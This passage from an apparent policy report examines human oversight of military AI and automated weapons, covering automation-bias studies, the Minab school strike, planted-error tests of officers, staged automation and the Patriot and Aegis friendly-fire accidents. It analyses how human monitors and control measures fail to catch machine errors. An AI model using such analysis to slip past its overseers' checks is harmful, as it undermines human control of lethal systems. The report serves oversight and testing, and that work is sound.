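Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much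 they understand. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the main measure counts sensible switches to correct advice together with switches to wrong advice. The regressions explain at most about 2% of the variation in switching, so an armed force couldn't select reliable officers by testing their knowledge of AI. The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than advice from any system an armed force would knowingly use. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who work with a good machine may therefore miss more of its errors than these participants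 did.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while testing barely changed how often civilians switched. The cadets' response is encouraging, because people should rely more on a system with better evidence behind it.

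Those rates are low partly because they are calculated over all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. A designer needs these higher figures because they estimate how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

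Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably greatly exaggerates their distrust of the machine. The number of trials matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right.

The comparison doesn't establish that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment accounts for only some of the differences between the groups. The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other kind, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, may matter more for an officer monitoring a warning system during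 an uneventful shift.

Evidence from outside the armed forces is less encouraging. Vaccaro and others, cited by Wilson and colleagues, reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Working together improved results when the human was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. This undermines the idea that adding a person always makes a system safer. The finding matters less for irreversible acts that require both the person and the machine to agree.

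### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), at least one American missile hit the school. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total at 157 to 168. Iranian officials say more than 175 people died.

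Press reports agree most closely on outdated intelligence as a cause. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two since about 2015. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building had changed. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

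The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old target data. A former official told the Associated Press that the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm. A former member of the civilian-harm office said the cuts had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

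The role of AI is much less clear. American forces used Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which ran partly on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But a former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that AI had anything to do with the school, and expected that the building had already been on an older list. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, along with old intelligence and reduced staff, though the article's headline mentions only the AI system. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials say that the systems mostly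 worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Post in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

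The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 26 November, so any account of the causes rests on anonymous officials and could change. In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that the investigation was nearly complete, but the Pentagon had not acknowledged even the preliminary results. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Around the same time, President Trump said that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible.

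If the press reports are right, a human approved the target and this did not prevent the mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". But an officer who checked the school against the target database would have found the same error that had put it on the list. This would be a common-cause failure, and it could have happened without any AI. The 2019 note and recent satellite images could have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had been required to look at them. Some targeting experts hope software will do part of this checking in future, for instance by comparing each target with public maps and referring discrepancies to a person.

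AI may still have made the mistake more likely by increasing the number of targets that people had to check. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing one target with a recent image takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, or a full shift for more than 60 people. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an Army unit using Maven could do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That leaves far fewer people who might recognise a school. The target was a fixed building and planners had at least weeks to prepare, so the enemy did not cause the shortage of time. Planners could have removed from the list any target that nobody had checked recently.

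### Testing the human with planted errors

An armed force can plant errors in a machine's output to measure how well its officers check it. Airport security already does something similar with software that inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. In a targeting system, the planted error might be a hospital labelled as a barracks. In a warning centre, it might be an attack that appears in the merged display but not in the raw sensor data.

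Suppose that over several months an armed force plants 200 errors among the cases its officers review, and the officers miss 50, a failure rate of 0.25. Suppose also that the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough to use, was based on a rate of 0.05. A true rate of 0.05 would produce only about 10 misses in 200, so bad luck can't explain the difference. The true rate is plausibly between about 0.19 and 0.31.

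The safety case has therefore understated the danger from this route by a factor of five. If the machine makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, about five get past the officers instead of one. In the first nuclear event tree above, where analysts also missed 1 false alarm in 20, the yearly rate of mistaken use rises from 1 in 100,000 to

2 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. That is 500 times the limit that Saltini and Pan propose. The force should withdraw its permission to use the system until it has either improved the checking or found the missing factor of five elsewhere.

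Two independent reviewers who each miss a quarter of the errors would both miss 6.25% of them (0.25 × 0.25), which is still too many. Giving a single reviewer a separate source of data may help more than adding a second reviewer.

The overall rate can also hide the cause. The table groups the same 200 errors by how many cases each officer had to review. All the figures are invented, and the refusal rate covers only real proposals, of which 2% are mistaken.

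| Cases per officer per hour | Errors planted | Errors caught | Failure rate | Typical decision time | Proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 76 | 0.05 | 7 minutes | 2.4% |
| 10 | 70 | 53 | 0.24 | 4 minutes | 1.9% |
| 20 | 50 | 21 | 0.58 | 1 minute | 0.9% |

At five cases an hour, the officers are about as good as the safety case assumed, although with only 80 planted errors the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. At 20 an hour, they miss more than half of the errors. If opening the raw sensor record takes two minutes, officers who typically decide in one minute can't be looking at it. The refusal rate is also evidence that they miss most errors, because officers who refuse 0.9% of proposals when 2% are mistaken have caught fewer than half of the mistakes. The force could limit each officer to five cases an hour. If it can't do that in wartime, it should use a failure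 rate of 0.58 in its wartime safety case.

Refusal rates and decision times come from ordinary logs, so a force can track them continuously between tests. Wilson and colleagues similarly propose surveying people who oversee AI about how often they override it. Neither refusal rates nor decision times are enough alone, because a high refusal rate may mean that officers are rejecting sound proposals, and a slow decision may come from someone who is confused or waiting for a colleague. An officer who refused everything would catch every planted error, so testers should also count how many sound proposals each officer refuses.

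The test should be hard to pass. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05 would require officers to miss no more than 4 of 200 planted errors. Even then, the result may overstate how well they catch real errors. If testers plant errors in one case in 50 and real ones occur in one in 1,000, officers will be more alert during the test than in normal service. Testers can also plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of, and a real one may be different. They should vary their methods, spread the errors over long periods and include some based on past accidents such as Minab.

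A planted error could itself set off an alert, as the training scenario did in November 1979, so each one needs a hidden label that blocks every real action. The mechanism that reads the label must not depend on the software under test. Nuclear warning centres should plant errors only in exercises on separate equipment. These exercises still cannot measure the president, the last human in the chain, because no president will sit through 200 realistic false alarms. A safety case for nuclear weapons should not rely on the president's ability to spot a false warning, but on the people and sensors that testers can measure.

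If commanders punish officers for missing errors in tests, officers will start refusing too many proposals or try to find out which cases are tests. The test results are more useful for changing workloads, displays and training. Commanders should also review how they have treated officers who refused a real proposal and turned out to be wrong, since other officers will notice, and it will affect how free they feel to refuse.

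### Approving each shot or supervising the system

Some writers think approving individual engagements is the wrong job for a person. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that last-minute human approval is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because time is short and people are under stress. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

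Santoro gives the example of a white van in a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. A soldier has to judge whether this van is the threat, based on its movements, its timing and what is normal in the area. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model, and that if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened. He accepts that a situation may be too unusual for the model, but doubts that one person under pressure would do better.

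Santoro would have people decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid harming civilians, and build that choice into the system. During operations, they would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, and intervene if they saw them. Engineers, buyers and commanders would share responsibility for mistakes according to what each had done. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from military doctrine in *Meaningful Human Command*. They would treat the machine somewhat like a subordinate under mission command, where a commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves the details to others. They concede that machines meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts.

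One of the argument's two conditions is that the human has no more information than the system. Santoro states this condition as part of the case he rejects. Petrov had more information, because he knew about the system's faults and what a real attack should look like. At Minab, people could have learned more by looking at a recent image. Where an independent source exists and there is time to use it, human approval of each act can prevent errors that no machine setting would remove.

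The other condition is that the force can tolerate the errors it needs to see before it recognises a system-wide failure. Suppose a fault raises a battery's error rate from 1% to 10%, and its supervisor stops it after the third mistake, which takes 30 shots on average. Three interceptors wasted on birds over the sea would be a minor loss, but three mistaken strikes on occupied buildings would be far too many, and the mistakes might not be discovered for weeks.

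Both conditions hold best for defences against drones, shells and short-range missiles in areas that commanders have cleared of civilian aircraft. These weapons fire often, their results are visible within seconds, and a gunner with two seconds to approve a shot can't add much. Supervision also suits a large group of drones that jam radars or search for mines. It is less suitable when friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed. In such airspace, the crew should approve any shot at an aircraft with people aboard, and commanders should arrange earlier warning to give the crew time to decide.

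Each planned strike on a fixed target needs its own approval, however many the software can propose. An offensive cyber weapon needs approval before release because a single release can affect thousands of machines. It also needs supervision afterwards in case it spreads. For nuclear weapons, supervision can't replace approval. There is no series of launches in which a supervisor could notice drift, and the first mistaken launch would be the disaster that supervision was supposed to prevent. Santoro's point about design still applies to the warning software, which produces thousands of outputs that engineers can compare with what happened.

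Where supervision replaces approval, it also needs testing. Watching a system that nearly always works is difficult, and Annett and Giordano expect supervisors to disengage. The West Point experiment did not measure this, since it left out failures to act when no alarm sounds. Testers can measure it in exercises by introducing a gradual fault, such as a sensor that slowly loses its alignment, and recording how many engagements pass before the supervisor stops the system. If a battery can fire 40 times before anyone notices, the harm from all 40 shots has to be included in its safety case.

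## Testing each increase in automation before it is made

An armed force should test every automation step before taking it, such as moving a battery from human approval of each shot to human supervision. A planned series of these steps, or automation ramp, can have five stages. The machine first runs in shadow mode, where it processes live data but its outputs have no effect. It then gives advice, acts after a person approves, acts unless a person vetoes, and finally acts alone within its delegation limit.

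### What each stage requires

The table applies the five stages to the invented battery that defends a town against drones.

| Stage | What the force must show first | What it measures during the stage | What sends the battery back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No output can reach a launcher or a crew's screen | Friendly aircraft labelled hostile, drones missed, errors in estimated harm | Any friendly aircraft labelled as a target |
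| Advice | An error rate below the agreed limit in shadow mode | How often crews follow wrong advice or reject right advice | Crews do worse with the advice than without it |
| Action after approval | Crews catch enough planted errors at a wartime workload | Planted errors caught, refusals, decision times | More missed errors than the safety case assumes |
| Action with a veto | Crews stop bad shots in time, even when the enemy jams some links | Share of proposals that crews examine, stop orders that fail | One failed stop order, or too few proposals examined |
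| Action alone | Estimates of harm accurate enough for the delegation limit | Actual harm after each shot, compared with the estimate | One shot above the threshold, or growing errors in the estimates |

The force should write these criteria down as numbers before a stage begins, because officers who are keen to reach the next stage will find reasons to excuse a failure. The duty officer should be able to return the battery to an earlier stage immediately, and the battery should move up again only after repeating the entry test.

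Some systems should never reach the later stages of automation. Nuclear warning software might eventually send routine notices to other command centres by itself, but it should only ever advise people on whether to declare an attack real or start bomber engines.

Test results, like delegation limits, apply only to the conditions in which the force obtained them. The AI Now Institute argues that nobody can evaluate military AI effectively "in the abstract". A battery that has passed every test beside an empty coast should therefore return to shadow mode when the force moves it near an airport.

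### Why success at one stage is weak evidence for the next

The software may stay the same from one stage to the next, but the people's job changes. Suppose the battery's software proposes a wrong shot 1 time in 100. While officers have to approve every shot, they catch 95% of the wrong ones, so 5 proposals in 10,000 end in a mistaken shot. That is one or two in 3,000 proposals, which looks like a good reason to move to a veto period. Under the veto, however, busy officers examine only 30% of the proposals and catch 90% of the mistakes among those, as in the earlier example of a battle. The rate of mistaken shots is now

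0.01 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.0073,

or 73 in 10,000. It has risen almost fifteenfold with the same software and the same officers.

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked for more than 35 years on the US Army's air defences, especially the Patriot missile system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that people who monitor a machine get out of practice at operating it. When something abnormal happens, they also notice it later, and take longer to resume control, than people who were operating the machine themselves. In 2004 an American general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect people to sustain that level of vigilance.

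Fooling a machine in shadow mode gains an enemy nothing and may reveal the trick, so a sensible enemy will wait until the machine can fire. A clean record in shadow mode may therefore include no attempts at deception. Before the last two stages, the force needs a team of its own people, with full knowledge of the delegation limit, to attack the system as an enemy would.

### The rule of three

The number of trials a stage needs depends on the failure rate that the force wants to rule out. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

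*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the rule of three, if a machine has no failures in *n* independent trials, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a force can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, because a machine that failed at least that often would pass all 3,000 trials no more than 5% of the time.

The rule also helps set the size of the next step. Suppose the force will accept an average of 0.1 mistaken shots before its next review. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the battery may fire 100 times before that review. Letting it fire 1,000 times would require a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 clean trials to support.

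Software that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. Software with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To be likely to pass, engineers therefore need software that is much better than required, or a longer test that allows some failures.

Independent trials are also hard to get. If testers produce 3,000 trials by slightly varying 30 recorded raids, they may have little more evidence than the 30 raids provide, and 30 trials without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1 in 10.

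### Failures and software updates

If one failure occurs in 3,000 trials, the force can claim only that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 630, instead of 1 in 1,000. To support 1 in 1,000, it needs about 4,750 trials after one failure and about 6,300 after two. It should set the test length in advance. If it stops at 3,000 trials when there are no failures but continues to 4,750 after one, it gives a bad machine two chances to pass. A machine with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

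After repairing the fault, engineers can't remove the failure from the record and still count the 2,999 successes, because the repaired software is a new version and those successes came from the old one.

By the same logic, the trial count goes back to zero after any update that could affect the machine's decisions, such as a retrained model or a new list of enemy missiles. Suppose the battery gets 20 usable trials a day, so 3,000 trials take 150 days. If the supplier updates the software every 90 days, no version gets beyond 1,800 trials, and the force can never support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 600.

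Engineers can test a new version faster by replaying old sensor recordings through it and examining every answer that has changed. This regression test checks whether the update has broken something that used to work. It is weaker than a new trial because the engineers may have tuned the update to the same recordings, and because it leaves out the crew's reaction to the new version. The force should therefore add fresh cases and a short test with crews.

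Delaying an update can be dangerous too. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, a timing error made the battery's tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. A test as long as a real deployment would have revealed the danger. Urgent fixes also need a fast route into service. Often the safest approach is to install the fix at once and move the system back a stage until the new version has its own record.

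### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley reports that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down missiles in a nuclear war. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Scuds arrived too fast for people to manage each interception and crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army left the war confident in the system. It then reduced crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in 1992, by his account to no effect. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance, according to *AI Safety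 and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met the criteria. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, had failed without the crew knowing.

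The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

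Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery, thinking it was the enemy's. Nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley describes how this precaution failed on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. So only the Tornado was lost with a human in the loop in the strict sense.

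These two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls:

- The IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot batteries, ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone".
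- Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

The board recommended giving operators more control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas and none had caused damage. The automation had worked well at missile defence, for which it became famous in 1991, but this was poor evidence that it would not engage friendly aircraft.

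Accounts differ on how much to blame the crews. A military investigation attributed the loss of the F/A-18 to operators at two batteries, according to a 2004 Washington Post report copied in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* traces the main cause to a development process that postponed user testing until it was too late to change the design. The Army already knew about some of the faults before the war, which supports Hawley and *Machine Failing*.

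### Tests that might have exposed the faults

For the Tornado, a shadow-mode test with friendly aircraft would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. Pilots could have flown the normal routes back to base, some with their IFF switched off, while testers recorded whether Patriot labelled any of them as missiles. *Machine Failing* reports that operational testing had already revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in crews' training. The Army had no rule that a finding like this blocks the next stage.

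Testers needed to look for difficult cases, such as a silent aircraft descending towards a radar, because counting ordinary flights would not have been enough. Even if 3,000 friendly aircraft had passed without a mistake, by the rule of three the failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 1,000, or 41 shootdowns in 41,000 flights.

The false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was harder to predict. According to *Machine Failing*, such tracks could appear when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. A test with one battery would have missed this problem, so testers would have needed to arrange several batteries as they would be deployed in a war.

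The standby arrangement also needed testing. Commanders meant it to reduce automation, but it combined automatic software with a manual switch, and crews had little time to learn how the two worked together. A drill with disabled launchers, a false missile track and an order to make ready might have shown that the order would cause a launch. A force should therefore rehearse each way of reducing automation before it needs to use it.

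The Army later changed Patriot's training and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script, so a force should value off-script tests most.

### Smaller steps on Aegis ships

Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, has modes similar to Patriot's. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a manual setting in which sailors identify each radar track. In Auto SM mode, the system identifies threats and prompts the crew to engage them manually. In Auto-Special, it fires by itself at anything that meets set conditions, but a person can halt the engagement.

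For a designer, the main difference between Patriot and Aegis is how finely people can adjust the automation. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points where operators can influence it. Aegis crews use what the Navy calls doctrine statements to specify in advance what the system may do with tracks that meet certain conditions. For example, they can automate IFF queries in one area without automating identification, and base identification on a track's location, speed and course.

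Automation can be increased in small steps. A commander could begin by letting the system fire on its own only at very fast, low objects in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, and widen the conditions as evidence accumulated. Each new set of conditions would need its own test, because a test of one configuration does not cover the others. Software versions need separate tests too. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists the specific Aegis versions that the Navy tested in the 2024 financial year.

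Finer control has not prevented accidents. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The test before each increase in automation should therefore include the system's crew and software, and the aircraft and ships that will operate alongside it.

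### Waymo's step back

California's restriction of driverless taxis in November 2026 is a civilian example of going back a step in automation. Waymo expands its driverless taxi service in stages that include closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

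Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five of the operating areas, out of 13, where it had allowed it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City service continued, with more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries, so the regulator acted on a warning sign instead of waiting for a crash. The regulator withdrew only the part of the service that had gone wrong. Waymo's average safety record would have given no reason to act. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, but that average covers all roads and is little guide to how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

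The return to freeways had been less successful. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second freeway halt of 2026. The regulator said cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo had probably resumed freeway driving without enough evidence that it had fixed this fault. The new restriction also covers its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so the company will have to gather at least some of its evidence elsewhere.

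An armed force would find such a reversal harder, because a battery under attack can't stop working while engineers look for a fix. Its crew has to take over, which requires skills they may have lost. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills needed to track aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Crews should regularly practise the stage below the one they normally use. If they can no longer perform it, the force should treat that as a reason to return to that stage before an emergency makes it necessary.

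### Whether an arms race leaves time for tests

Armed forces may object that they don't have time for five stages of testing while a rival automates faster. ARI, an American AI policy group that favours stricter rules, takes the argument seriously. The side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage in battle, and autonomous weapons can keep working when an enemy jams their communications. In January 2026 the Pentagon called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". ARI interprets this as a judgement that moving slowly is worse than moving before anyone has resolved the safety problems.

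Testing can take months. DOT&E reports that a user test of one Patriot software build began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013, after a second regression test. In a war, an enemy may have changed its weapons during those eight months.

But skipping the tests can lose more time than it saves. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. By luck, there were no more missiles to intercept, but an enemy with more could have exploited this.

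Much of the delay also comes from testing late. Hawley describes an "irreversible waterfall", in which developers settle the requirements first and leave most evaluation until the system is nearly complete. If they find a serious fault then, they must either accept it or undertake an expensive redesign. Developers can find such faults while they are still cheap to correct by testing prototypes with crews.

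*Machine Failing* offers the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as evidence that software can be fixed quickly. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had developed the flight-scheduling program, and it patched the program during the 17-day operation, which evacuated more than 120,000 people. This is encouraging for planning software, where people can notice a bad schedule and correct it, but it is weak evidence for weapons, because a missile strike can't be undone.

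A force that needs a new system quickly can also put it into service early at a lower stage. Software that has passed shadow mode can advise crews while it builds the record it needs to do more. Shadow mode need not delay anything, since it runs alongside the existing system. Several batteries can also pool their trials. Ten batteries with 20 usable trials a day each would reach 3,000 in 15 days, instead of the 150 days one battery would need, provided they were not all watching the same aircraft.

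Testing needs staff, and the United States may soon have fewer testers. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), although a draft defence bill would give the office new duties. If testing capacity fell in proportion, a queue of work that now takes eight months would take two years. The effect might be smaller, because the Army and Navy carry out many of the tests themselves. But the services also want the weapons, and the test office's role is to check their results independently. Officials who accept the cut will have a weaker case for skipping a stage on the grounds that testing is too slow.

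## What tests cannot show about rare disasters

A few thousand clean trials may be enough to let a battery fire on drones by itself, but nuclear launch needs far stronger evidence. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 possible threats to North America in 18 months, or roughly 100 a year. Suppose software alone decided how to respond to each one, and its designers adopted the accident limit that Saltini and Pan suggest, a yearly chance of mistaken launch below 1 in 10,000,000. The chance of a mistaken launch on any one alarm could then be at most

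0.0000001 / 100 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion independent, realistic trials without a failure. At 100 real alarms a year, that would take 30 million years.

Simulation is faster. A computer that ran one simulated alarm a second would need 95 years to run three billion, and 1,000 computers would need about five weeks. But if each trial took an officer three minutes, the same number would be a year's full-time work for 75,000 people. Only software could go through that many trials, and the results would be useful only if the simulated alarms resembled real ones and testers knew the right answer to each.

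### What engineers found in 1993

Engineers met this problem in aircraft and reactors long before anyone proposed AI for nuclear warning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software allowed to fail on no more than one 10-hour flight in a billion. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

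Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli of NASA used data from a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If it kept improving at that pace, it would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. A program that gets one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. But they added that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. The exception therefore may not cover nuclear warning software, even if it faces an alarm only every few days.

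Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean record can prove. For an observer who starts with no view of a program's reliability, and has watched it run for *t₀* hours without failing, they calculated that the chance of another *t* hours without a failure is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

After observing a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, testers can give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. They would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to give it the same chance of completing another billion.

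Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and how the answers were marked. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a simulator omits the kind of false alarm that would fool the software. Three billion trials without a failure on that simulator would leave this doubt almost unchanged. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, the same figure as in the nuclear alarm example.

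### Dividing the task among several safeguards

An event tree could replace the three billion trials with far fewer if the safeguards fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 alarms would then all fail together once in a billion alarms, and testers could check each safeguard with only 3,000 failure-free trials.

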